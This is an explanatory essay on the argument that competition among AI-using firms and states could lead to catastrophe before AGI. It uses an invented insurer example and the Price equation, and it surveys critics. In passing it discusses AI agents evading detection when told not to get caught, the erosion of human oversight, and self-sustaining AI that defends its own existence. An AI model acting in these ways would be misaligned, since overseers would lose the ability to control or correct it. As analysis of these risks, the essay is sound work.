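# AI in the hands of competing firms and states as a route to catastrophe before AGI: the selection-pressure argument and its critics

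## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Companies and governments increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to compete. According to the selection-pressure argument, this is dangerous in itself, because rivals who rely on AI face constant pressure to take whatever advantage comes soonest, even if it makes a disaster more likely later. On this view, the disaster could happen before anyone has built an AI system that matches people across the board, and without any person or machine intending it.

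The argument combines work by different authors, who do not all draw the same conclusion. Hendrycks (2023) supplies much of the reasoning about competition in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, but he worries most about future agents more intelligent than people. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) start from power and information rather than evolution, and argue that AI well short of human level can already add to the risk of human extinction. The combined claim goes further than either paper, so each step needs its own support.

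### Selection, symbiosis and degrees of harm

A *selection pressure* is a persistent tendency for organisations, practices or systems with some trait to survive, grow or attract imitators more than those without it. The idea comes from biology, but it applies even without genes, wherever differences affect success and the successful version can spread. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies it directly to AI models, on the grounds that developers deploy more copies of some models than of others, training produces variants, and the variants compete for computing power. A model whose behaviour leads people to run more copies of it becomes more common, whether or not the model has that goal.

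*AI-corporation symbiosis* means a lasting mutual dependence in which a firm relies on AI to compete and the AI gets its money, data and computing power from the firm. A firm that would lose its market if it switched off its AI meets this definition, while one that only uses a chatbot to tidy its emails does not. *AI-state symbiosis* is the same relation between AI and a government, through defence, policing, administration or revenue. Neither term is established. The computer scientist Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, used "symbiosis" in passing when describing firms and states as hybrids of people and technology, and most authors describe the relation in other words.

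AI systems that depend on people will not necessarily treat them well. Lo and Zhao point out that a family of AI models may need human resources to spread and still gain no competitive advantage from making people better off, because its rivals share the benefits of a thriving population without contributing to them.

The size of the harm matters as much as its cause. *Serious harm* injures many people but leaves courts, markets and governments able to repair it. A *recoverable catastrophe* breaks many of those institutions, but people can rebuild. The Second World War, which killed tens of millions, was recoverable in this sense. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. This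 definition covers permanent dictatorship and irreversible collapse as well as extinction, so billions of people could survive an existential catastrophe.

The argument also uses Ord's concept of an existential *risk factor*, which is something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, or weakens the response to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might kill no more people than earlier wars did but still push governments to build more dangerous weapons. Much of the case for danger before AGI concerns risk factors, which makes it easier to defend but less dramatic than the word "existential" suggests.

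### Where "before AGI" falls

In this argument, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Other definitions differ. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues leave out economic value and ask whether a system matches a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, but the zero still illustrates how a system can be very good at paid work and fail a definition based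 on human psychology.

These differences became a public issue in September 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had put his name to the ten-area definition, replied that Astra falls short of the usual definitions, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

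The best-known test result is consistent with both sides' views. The ARC Prize Foundation puts AI systems into unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% when the software around it let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% in the standard set-up the foundation uses to compare companies. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

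The dispute over whether AGI has already arrived intensified in November but was not settled. On the 20th Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had developed with the company's model Claude. Inc. Russia reported that by the 27th a mathematician at MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks and the proof had passed all the main ones, though the institute that offers a prize for it had not yet recognised it. Elon Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was already here. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no machine can yet drive a car under all conditions, which most seventeen-year-olds learn to do in about twenty hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk,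 AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, who re-coined the term AGI in 2001, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, which assumes that AGI has not yet arrived.

Workplace evidence partly supports the doubters. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, that the tasks AI completes reliably are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. He is advocating a position, and he largely leaves out Anthropic because it has not released comparable data. His point is still relevant because the definition above concerns work, not puzzles.

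So "before AGI" makes more sense as a condition than as a date, since the period has already ended if Brockman is right and may last much longer if LeCun is. The condition is that the harm does not depend on any system that can do nearly all intellectual work. Read this way, the argument does not depend on whether Astra counts as AGI. But as systems come closer to doing everything, this danger becomes harder to distinguish from the more familiar danger of AGI.

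The argument assumes AI that does particular jobs cheaply and well enough that a rival who refuses it falls behind. It also assumes that such systems can carry out multi-step work with little supervision, at least in some important trades. Astra does this kind of work unevenly, with OpenAI reporting scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating business workflows. Some versions of the argument also need AI with a dangerous speciality. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues say that AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, and AI that can run a cyber campaign against critical infrastructure, could each arrive before or after AGI.

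The argument needs AI to replace only some human workers, provided they include people in posts where they used to be able to stop things. It does not assume that AI systems are conscious or form their own goals. It also does not assume what the same list calls "self-sustaining AI", which could acquire resources and defend its own existence indefinitely, or "replacement AI", which would make human labour economically obsolete.

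### Five premises and two insurers

The argument has five premises:

1. Firms and states pursue goals that only partly match people's interests, and AI makes them better at pursuing those goals.
2. Competition selects among the firms and states, among their practices, or among the AI systems they use.
3. That selection favours short-term advantage even where it endangers everyone.
4. AI weakens the human checks that used to limit the damage.
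5. The harm can become catastrophic before AGI.

An invented case shows how they fit together. Alder and Birch sell home insurance to equal numbers of customers in the same region. Alder employs people to assess claims, while Birch lets an AI system decide them.

Both firms want to collect more in premiums than they pay out, while their customers want a fair payment after a fire. These interests overlap, since an insurer that never paid would soon have no customers, but only in part (premise 1). Birch's system makes them diverge further. It decides a claim in minutes and learns which refusals people tend to accept without contesting them. An assessor at Alder can still decide that a rule makes no sense in a particular case and quietly pay, but at Birch the rule is built into the software. Hillis noticed this change in companies generally.

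Birch saves money and cuts its premiums. Suppose it then grows by 8% a year and Alder by 2%. After ten years Birch has about 64% of their combined customers, so its way of handling claims applies to most of their policies, although neither firm has changed its methods. This is selection among firms. Alder's board will more probably buy a similar system before then, which is selection among practices. The supplier, meanwhile, sells several versions of its software, and insurers renew the version that saves them the most, which is selection among AI systems (premise 2). The distinction matters because an objection to one kind of selection may not apply to the others.

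Nothing so far shows that competition favours bad behaviour. It would reward good behaviour if customers chose the insurer that pays promptly. Premise 3 requires a harm that comes late or falls on somebody else. Suppose years of low payouts persuade Birch that it can hold smaller reserves, and it cuts premiums again. Alder keeps enough money for the kind of flood that has a one-in-thirty chance of striking in any year. The chance that no such flood comes within ten years is about 71%. Birch will therefore probably have a decade of growth before a flood tests its reserves, and throughout that time Alder will have to explain to its owners why its rival is growing so much faster. If Alder has copied Birch by the time the flood comes, it will ruin both insurers.

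Hendrycks describes a related pressure on the instructions that firms give their AI. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break the law, and will tend to perform better. Birch can give a similar instruction without asking for anything illegal, by telling the system to minimise payouts while keeping complaints just below the level that triggers an inspection.

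Assessors might once have stopped this by refusing, leaking documents or striking, managers by reopening old files, and the regulator's inspectors by questioning whoever made a decision. Birch has dismissed most of its assessors, and after a few years hardly anyone there can redo the work by hand (premise 4). Hendrycks expects oversight to fade in this way. In his hypothetical story, people check the outputs carefully at first, months or years pass without a correction, and the firm drops the checks to save money. The story shows how control could be lost, but it is not evidence that it has been. At the level of the state, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments serve people largely because they depend on them, and that AI could reduce that dependence.

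When the flood comes, thousands of families with valid claims get nothing, which is serious harm. If every large insurer in the country ran the same software and held the same thin reserves, the failures could spread to the banks that hold the mortgages, and a bad enough chain of failures might amount to a recoverable catastrophe. But these failures could not plausibly end humanity. The existential form of premise 5 requires the same pattern in weapons, power grids or biological research, or in so many systems at once that societies lose the means to recover. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer causal routes of this kind as a hypothesis, and they set aside whether AI's benefits outweigh the added risk. One can therefore accept the first four premises and find them very worrying, but still doubt the fifth.

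### The main lines of criticism

Some critics deny that organisations evolve at all. Organisations do not reproduce, and a board that imitates a rival changes what it copies, so selection may be little more than a metaphor. Others accept the metaphor but think the pressure is weak, because luck, brand, size and political protection keep firms alive for decades whatever they do about safety. Courts, regulators, elections and the press also correct harm, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik reminded Hillis that people on average became healthier as corporations and nation-states grew. People may also stay indispensable. A reply to the forum post *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?* argues that firms and states rely on human beings and have no incentive to get rid of them. Lo and Zhao's model supports this hope for as long as AI needs human help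 to recover from failures and people direct that help to the systems that benefit them. A last group thinks the real danger lies elsewhere. Some of them worry about AGI and what follows it, including the Meta executive Alexandr Wang, who warned about losing control of superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Others worry about people who would use AI to seize power on purpose.

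## Whether firms and states have goals of their own, and what AI adds

Newspapers report what China wants and what General Motors is trying to do. Whether states and firms literally have such goals matters to the selection-pressure argument. If a firm's goals are simply those of the people in it, then AI strengthens those people, and the problem is the familiar one of what they want. If an organisation can keep pursuing something that none of its members would choose, AI may strengthen a pursuit that nobody is in a position to stop.

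### From Wiener to "hybrid superintelligences"

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned of machines of flesh and blood as well as machines of metal. The machines of flesh and blood were bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations that use people "as cogs and levers and rods" and not as responsible human beings. He thought it mattered little what a machine was made of, because anyone who hands a decision to either kind gets a good answer only by asking the right question. He worried that responsibility disappears when everyone carries out a step and no one judges the whole, though he did not claim that an army thinks.

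Hillis took up this passage in an essay for the collection *Possible Minds* (2019) and made a stronger claim. He pointed out that even the bureaus of Wiener's day needed telephones and tabulating machines, and that today's organisations could not run without computer networks and databases. He called these organisations "hybrid superintelligences" because they know more and can plan more elaborately than any one person. He also argued that their goals are real, not a figure of speech, because they direct action, although they often contradict one another and depend partly on what the members want.

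Hillis argues in his talk *Emergences* that goals can emerge without anyone choosing them. His example is Facebook, where nobody decided to help conspiracy-theory groups, but the groups grew out of the business model. This looks more like a side effect than a goal. An outcome is better evidence of a goal if the organisation returns to it after a disturbance. Suppose Birch, the invented insurer that lets AI decide its claims, appoints a chief executive who pays doubtful claims generously. Profits fall, the board replaces her, and her successor brings back the old policy. If the same thing happens ten years later under an entirely different board, low payouts are a goal of Birch in a limited but useful sense, whatever the directors privately prefer. This fits Hillis's remark that large organisations come to treat the influence of their own members as noise.

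He then argues that no individual can control such an organisation, citing the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. The law concerns a regulator that tries to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. In the simplest case, the same response to two different disturbances never produces the same result. A regulator who faces 1,000 kinds of disturbance with only 10 responses then cannot hold the results to fewer than 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 kinds, and could reduce that number only by having more responses. In Hillis's version, a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls. He adds that heads of state constantly complain that people expect them to solve problems they cannot solve.

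Hillis's conclusion goes further than the law does. Only the variety that affects the outcome one cares about matters, and this is usually far less than everything going on inside the organisation. A driver can stop a car without following each piston, and a court can close a company that it could never run. The law does explain why no chief executive decides what every clerk does, and why a small inspectorate misses most of what happens in a large bank, but it doesn't rule out blunt limits. AI can also widen the range of responses available to both firms and the public bodies that supervise them, if those bodies can afford as much of it as the firms.

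Software also strengthens the organisation by removing the staff's discretion to bend rules, as Hillis noticed and Birch illustrates. Each bent rule was a small departure from the organisation's goal. Removing discretion also has benefits, since it allowed clerks to take bribes and turn away people they disliked. Hillis was speaking in 2019 about fixed rules, whereas newer AI systems interpret instructions in ordinary language and can make exceptions. Whoever writes the instructions then decides which exceptions are allowed for every customer.

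Information technology also lets organisations grow. Hillis says that most firms used to become less efficient as they got bigger and could not hold together, but that the technology let a firm fill a skyscraper with people whose only job was to coordinate it by calling one another. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the East India Company had been huge, and had trained its clerks to write and calculate in a uniform way so that one could replace another. Hillis replied that Google can check whether everyone follows a policy, which the Company could not do. Size may also change what an organisation pursues. The political scientist Robert Axelrod observed in the same discussion that a small restaurant tries to make money and survive, while a large chain also tries to control its surroundings, including the rules that govern restaurants.

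Finally, AI creates a feedback loop, because organisations that are good at gathering money spend some of it on AI, which makes them better at gathering money. When Hillis spoke, corporations were paying for most large-scale AI and states were catching up, so he compared AI to the brain or nervous system of a body that already had goals. The loop need not keep accelerating, because each round of spending has to earn back more than it costs, and rivals buy AI too. Hillis himself expected limits on the attention, money and electricity that these organisations could get.

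Perhaps the clearest account of what AI adds comes from the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, who suggested that the problem is that it lets firms do old things better. Technology companies often say this is all they are doing. Engineers who train AI deliberately stop a system from fitting its objective too closely, because a close fit brings out the objective's flaws. Inefficiency may have limited firms in the same way. An insurer with a clumsy way of spotting customers who will not appeal can exploit only some of them. With an accurate method, it can exploit nearly all of them without any change in its objective.

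### Corporations as creatures, markets as machines

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, had reached a similar view from the standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. A corporation fits this definition. Its knowledge is in its databases, memos and the heads and habits of its staff, and it draws conclusions through its business procedures. A tiny company is hard to tell apart from its founder, but a large one is a separate agent. Apple dismissed its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if they had been the same agent.

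That example shows that a firm is distinct from its founder. It does not show that the firm has a goal nobody inside it holds, and Kuipers grants that one can also describe the dismissal as office politics among senior managers. A forum post, *The UFAI among us* ("unfriendly AI"), has a neater test. Joe works for Apple and wants more money for Joe. If Apple had taken over its employees' goals, it would try to enrich Joe, but it tries to enrich Apple. Several commenters were unconvinced. One said that "money for Apple" means money for the shareholders, who chose that purpose. Another said that if the founders had wanted cheese, the company would want cheese too. These replies establish that a firm's goals start with people, but not that people can change them later. The commenter who defended the shareholders agreed that such goals have massive inertia. He thought this right, because someone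 who bought shares for retirement does not want managers to change their minds about where the profits go.

Kuipers describes corporations as powerful creatures that are probably not conscious and have no conscience, because they cannot feel guilt or shame. They have no fixed lifespan, so they can benefit from compound interest for many decades. He thinks the danger from hostile robots is very small. He fears that corporations could subjugate people rather than wipe them out, and compares this to the position of chickens and dairy cows, which do not face extinction. He also imagines automation taken to its limit, in a financial corporation with no human workers or shareholders, but he considers such a future avoidable.

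Leggett (2021), in *Feeding the Beast*, treats the whole corporate market as one computer. A computer is anything that turns inputs into outputs by following rules, and it can be entirely mechanical, like the one Charles Babbage designed. In a market, the inputs are supply and demand, traders process them by making offers and contracts, and the output is an allocation of goods. Leggett gives three reasons why a market of corporations maximises the return on capital above everything else. Limited liability means investors can lose only what they put in, so most care only about the return. The law obliges managers to put shareholder value first. Firms with the highest returns attract more capital and expand.

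He compares this machine with the superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described, which would preserve itself, keep its goal intact, acquire resources and improve its own thinking. Leggett argues that the market does all of this. Wealth buys influence over the media and politicians, which protects the system, and the system's demand for computing has produced ever faster computers. Those computers help firms predict and manipulate behaviour, pay less for labour and bend regulation. He concludes that the machine is almost certainly an existential threat, because it values human life and the environment only where returns depend on them.

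The legal part of this claim is too strong. Kuipers reviewed the American cases, including a 1919 judgment that a business exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and a 2010 ruling against the directors of Craigslist. Courts nevertheless presume that a board is acting in the company's interest, and they let it consider employees, customers and the community if it can justify doing so by the long-term value to shareholders. The board has a duty to get shareholders the highest price, and ignore everyone else, only once a sale of the company is inevitable. A corporation that owns a lot of farmland could therefore legally spend heavily on preventing climate change. If firms neglect the future, competition and impatient investors are more likely causes than the law.

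Leggett's exception is also broad. As long as returns depend on healthy workers, solvent customers and a habitable planet, a system that values these only as means still has some reason to protect them, though each firm may leave the expense to the others. His conclusion therefore also requires that returns are ceasing to depend on people. AI might cause this, but the market's resemblance to a computer is not evidence that it will.

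The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used the same resemblance in 2017 to explain the fear of AI itself. In a passage quoted by the blogger Boucher, Chiang says that Silicon Valley's capitalists imagine the world ending through "a form of unchecked capitalism, disguised as a superintelligent AI". He thinks they have unconsciously made a devil in their own image. He may be right about their motives, but that would not settle whether the fear is justified. Firms could already be out of control, and superintelligent software could still be dangerous for other reasons.

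### What kind of symbiosis

Hillis used the word "symbiosis" for relationships between organisations. He said that corporations and states were taking advantage of effects "like symbiosis", and the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram replied that business calls these strategic partnerships. Hillis agreed, and added that a company can acquire another's genetic material by buying it. Anyone who applies the word to a firm and its AI therefore needs a justification, which Hillis did not supply.

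Biologists generally call any close and lasting association between species a symbiosis, including the harmful ones. In a mutualism both sides gain, like fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them. In parasitism one side gains at the other's expense. A relationship is obligate for a partner that cannot survive without it. Figs and fig wasps need each other, while a tapeworm cannot live without a host, but a dog would be better off without its tapeworm. Who benefits is therefore a separate question from who depends on whom, and either can change without the other.

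Birch looks like the host of its AI because it provides the money and the customers' data, but it may be the more dependent partner if it rents the system from a supplier that also runs copies for other insurers in its data centre. The dependence would be obligate only for Birch, which could not process its claims if the contract ended, while the supplier would lose one customer among many. Both may do well for some years. Once Birch has dismissed its assessors, however, the supplier can raise the price until it takes almost all of the gain. The relationship has then moved from mutualism towards parasitism without any change in the software, and the party that profits is another corporation. Birch's customers can lose out under either arrangement, because a mutualism between two partners need not benefit anyone else.

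If an AI has no interests, it is odd to say that it benefits. Biologists avoid this problem by counting descendants, so a bacterium can be a partner without wanting anything. By that standard, a model does well when people run more copies of it. But dairy cows also do extremely well by that standard, and Kuipers chose the cow to illustrate subjugation. People and AI-run firms could therefore have a relationship that biologists would count as a flourishing mutualism, even if the people hated it.

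Something can exist in many copies, as hammers do, without being a partner in the evolutionary sense. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that a partner must belong to a lineage of its own, which varies, reproduces and passes on its traits. A dam can outlast the beavers that built it and affect their descendants, but it has no such lineage and remains part of their surroundings. In Rainey's view, today's large language models mostly fail this test because developers retrain and update them, so they persist and accumulate improvements without reproducing. They can still alter the conditions under which people compete. Lo and Zhao, by contrast, treat the deployment of more copies as a kind of reproduction. If AI lineages did come to reproduce, Rainey expects that their interests could diverge from people's, and that keeping the two aligned would take policing,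 sanctions or the freedom to choose another partner.

In 2025, Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI might become a single *evolutionary individual*, a unit on which selection acts as a whole. Single cells became animals through a transition of this kind. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces the opening of their article. Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI that cannot copy itself but advises and mediates throughout society. Competition favours it because it coordinates people well. A full transition would also need inheritance. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that this could be as simple as copying the algorithms on parents' devices to their children's devices.

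Rainey writes in the 2026 paper that companies vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a portable AI system held all of a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, its owners could copy the system to a new site and recruit new people around it. He expects such companies would keep staff who complied with the system and lose those who did not. Whether firms already evolve without this kind of copying is disputed.

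The most disturbing part of Rainey's account is the precedent of the complex cell, which began as an association between two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the side that starts a partnership ends up in command, so people could end up in the mitochondrion's position. Rainey calls the analysis speculative. A press release on the 2025 article from the German science news service idw is more optimistic. It says that the parts often lost their autonomy in the great transitions, but that the result was more complex and stable organisation, and that the outcome with AI will depend more on institutions than on technology. A stable whole can still be bad for its parts, although Hillis thinks that a cell is generally better off in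 a body, even though it had to give up reproducing. Even a true composite might have no mind of its own, and Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation it would need to have one.

In the selection-pressure argument, "symbiosis" means only lasting mutual dependence, which Birch and its supplier already have, even if unequally. The argument does not require any merger. The biology is mainly useful as a warning against assuming that symbiosis is beneficial.

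### The record of firms and states so far

If large organisations with their own goals are so dangerous, we might expect them to have done more damage by now. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, develops this objection by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard argument about superhuman AI. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Their goals differ from ours, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right ones. Corporations also outperform individuals and accumulate power. It should follow that the future will very likely be bad, yet hardly anyone thinks that corporations as such will destroy humanity, so something must be missing from the argument. Grace is criticising the case about superhuman AI, but her objection applies directly to Leggett, who accepts the conclusion she expects her readers to reject.

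One answer is that firms consist of people, who can restrain them by refusing orders, warning an inspector or leaking a file. Grace replies that the argument about AI should then include this difference. The selection-pressure argument does include it, in the premise that AI weakens human checks. Kuipers gives a reason to take that premise seriously. If a corporation has no conscience, any shame or sympathy in its decisions has to come from the people inside it. But people were never a reliable check. The East India Company was made up entirely of people, and Hillis noted that it "did some pretty inhuman things".

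Grace also doubts that having a goal means pursuing it by every possible means. Many systems between a thermostat and a perfect maximiser push towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She imagines AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts but never considers manipulating everyone's brain, because it was not built to do that. Birch's attachment to low payouts is a modest goal of this kind. Her point is reassuring to anyone who fears a single machine taking over the world, but less so here, because the harm in question comes from many organisations competing with one another, each in pursuit of a modest goal.

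The speed at which firms improve themselves also matters. Some commenters on *The UFAI among us* held that a corporation cannot rapidly make itself more intelligent, and that rivals, governments and customers constrain it. Another answered that a present-day firm sent back to the 1950s, with only the technology of the time, would still outcompete its rivals through its methods alone. If so, firms do improve themselves, but over decades, which gives legislators time to respond. The good record of the past would stop being a guide only if AI shortened that time considerably.

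Corporations may also be the wrong comparison, since the most powerful organisations are governments. States hold enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity and have come close to using them several times, and some have brought disaster on millions of their own citizens. Companies may have a better record partly because governments forbid them such weapons. If "state" replaces "corporation" in Grace's version of the argument, the conclusion sounds less absurd but still does not follow. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted for ever, and citizens can sometimes vote one out. The record of states is better evidence that large organisations can endanger humanity than that they gradually move towards doing so.

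Gopnik objected to Hillis that organisations with powers and goals of their own date from industrialisation, and that people became much healthier in the same period. She asked how Google differs from Josiah Wedgwood, who was already enforcing uniform policies in his pottery works in the eighteenth century, and suggested that power shifted more between 1730 and 1850 than it is shifting now. The physicist Seth Lloyd answered, without giving figures, that people in England died younger, ate worse food and were shorter in those years, as factories took workers from the countryside and had them work ninety hours a week. Both could be right if the gains in health came later, to the descendants of the workers who had been harmed.

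Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* suggests a more general reply to Gopnik, which is that pursuing profit was for a long time close to improving people's lives but not identical to it. Griffiths's point would explain why the two might diverge now, as firms get better at pursuing profit. But this reply is compatible with any amount of past progress, so it needs separate evidence that they are diverging, and Hillis did not provide any. When Gopnik pressed him on why the present should be a tipping point, Hillis said that there could be one and that he was not sure when. He also explained that by "now" he meant a period that included the railway and the telegraph. If that is the right period, AI continues a trend that began about two centuries ago, and people's lives got better for most of that time.

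## Whether competing firms evolve

A firm that pursues a harmful goal may be an isolated case. Competition makes firms in general more dangerous only if the traits that help some firms grow persist, and then either spread to other firms or become more common because the firms that have them gain market share. Biologists have a formula for this kind of change, and much of the dispute over whether corporations evolve is about the size of its two terms.

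### The Price equation

The Price equation, which bears the name of the geneticist George Price, splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission. For firms, one can write it like this:

ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

Here z is a firm's trait. If the trait is cutting safety, z is 1 for a firm that cuts safety and 0 for one that does not. Z is the average of z over all firms, weighted by their size, so in this example it is the share of the industry held by firms that cut safety. ΔZ is the change in Z over one period. A firm's growth factor, w, is its size at the end of the period divided by its size at the start, and W is the average growth factor. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which measures how far growth and the trait go together. It equals the average of wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. E is an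 average over all firms, and Δz is the change in a firm's own trait during the period.

Suppose all firms start at the same size. Half of them cut safety and grow by a factor of 1.2, while the rest stay the same size. The average growth factor is then 1.1. The average of w × z is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the product of the two averages is 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the covariance is 0.05. Dividing this by 1.1 gives about 0.045. If no firm changes its safety practices, the second term is zero, and the cutters' share rises from 50% to about 54.5%.

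Now suppose that a quarter of the cutters lose the practice in each period, perhaps because a new manager dislikes it or because the staff who knew how to get away with it have left. Selection is as strong as before, but the second term is now 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.25) ÷ 1.1, or about −0.136, which is three times as large as the first and opposite in sign. The share falls to about 41%, and the practice is dying out even though firms that cut safety still grow by a fifth while their rivals don't grow.

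With these growth rates, the practice lasts only if fewer than one cutter in six drops it in each period, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. The share eventually settles at 40% if one in ten drops it, 70% if one in twenty does, and 94% if one in a hundred does. A fairly small improvement in how well firms retain a practice can therefore decide whether it disappears or becomes normal.

Imitation also enters through the second term. If nobody gave up the practice and a tenth of the safe firms copied it in each period, imitation would add 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.045, which is as much as the cutters gain from their extra growth.

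### The case that corporations do not evolve

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used the Price equation to answer Perry Metzger, who had claimed that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how strong that pressure is. He argued that corporations compete, sometimes spin off new companies and sometimes die, but the new companies do not much resemble the old ones. Much of a corporation's character comes from a few senior people, who cannot be copied into a new company.

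If a firm's great-great-grandchildren no longer resemble it, selection can build up over four generations at most. In the worked example, four periods with perfect transmission roughly double the ratio of cutters to other firms. That raises a practice from 50% of the industry to about 67%, but a rare one only from 1% to about 2%. DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. A gene with a 3% advantage can therefore last the 768 generations that Yudkowsky says it needs to spread, and another gene can then build on it. He thought corporations had been through ten generations at most, which would limit selection even if they copied themselves perfectly.

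He accepts that bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, so the firms we see are better than a random sample of all that ever started. But he compares this to the night sky, where we see more of the stars that burn for a long time, even though a star's long life does nothing to make later stars burn longer. He thinks the complicated features of corporations come from human design. People work out an elaborate new way of organising a business, and the market adds only a small amount of information, which is whether the business went bankrupt.

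This is a good argument against expecting firms to evolve anything intricate by blind selection, but it is much weaker against the claim that they will become careless. A commenter on the essay pointed out that selection can have dramatic results without producing new complexity. He imagined tiny self-copying machines with a circuit that limits their copying. One mutation that disables the circuit is enough for that machine's descendants to multiply without limit. Cutting safety is like disabling the circuit, since a firm does not have to develop anything to stop carrying out an inspection. If a firm does need something intricate, such as a scheme for misleading the regulator, its lawyers can design it deliberately.

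Yudkowsky also points out that selection depends on how much competitors differ. If every insurer held exactly the legally required reserves, the covariance between thin reserves and growth would be zero, however profitable thinner reserves might be. Besides punishing offenders, a well-enforced minimum standard therefore removes the differences that selection would act on.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at existing companies. Some companies remain far more efficient than others in the same industry for years. If the best ones could copy themselves, the descendants of one superb company from fifty years ago would by now have taken over industry after industry. Branwen argues that this has not happened because corporations cannot replicate, although they vary and the market selects among them. A large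 company's new subsidiary may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful, and a company that it buys tends to keep its old character. Many companies cannot even preserve their own culture as they age. He thinks the failures of the Medici bank look strikingly like those of banks today.

Markets have a different function in his account. A company works mostly by planning. A cleaning contractor, for example, assigns its janitors to floors instead of having them bid for floors. Planning is fast and can use a lot of information, but a company can plan very efficiently for the wrong thing. Profit and bankruptcy are a slow outer check on this. The check is extremely crude, because a bankruptcy is a single piece of feedback on millions or billions of decisions, and nobody can be sure whether the accountant, the research budget or a war abroad was to blame. But it does stop a company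 from following a mistaken plan forever.

Branwen's check on firms is whether they stay solvent, which does not protect other people from the dangers a firm creates. Markets correct only the mistakes that show up in a firm's accounts, and only after those mistakes have become expensive. Birch, the invented insurer with thin reserves, passes the solvency test every year until the flood comes, and a firm whose product might one day cause a disaster passes it for as long as customers pay.

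Branwen may also exaggerate how badly firms copy themselves. A retail chain that opens a new branch reproduces much of itself, including its procedures, suppliers and stock system. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, report that the share of American retail sales made by firms with a single shop fell from half in 1977 to a third in 2007, almost entirely because of the rise of large national chains. The chains' shops were about 35% more productive, and advances in information technology probably helped them to expand. But this change took thirty years, and is equivalent to the rest of the industry growing about 2.3% a year faster than the single shops, compared with a gap of 20% in the worked example.

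### Selection without births

Economists described selection among firms long before Yudkowsky wrote, and their version does not require firms to reproduce. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that the economy can favour successful behaviour even though managers face too much uncertainty to know which decision will bring the most profit. A plant seems to grow towards the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster. Similarly, firms that happen to suit their conditions prosper, whether or not anyone in them understands why. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

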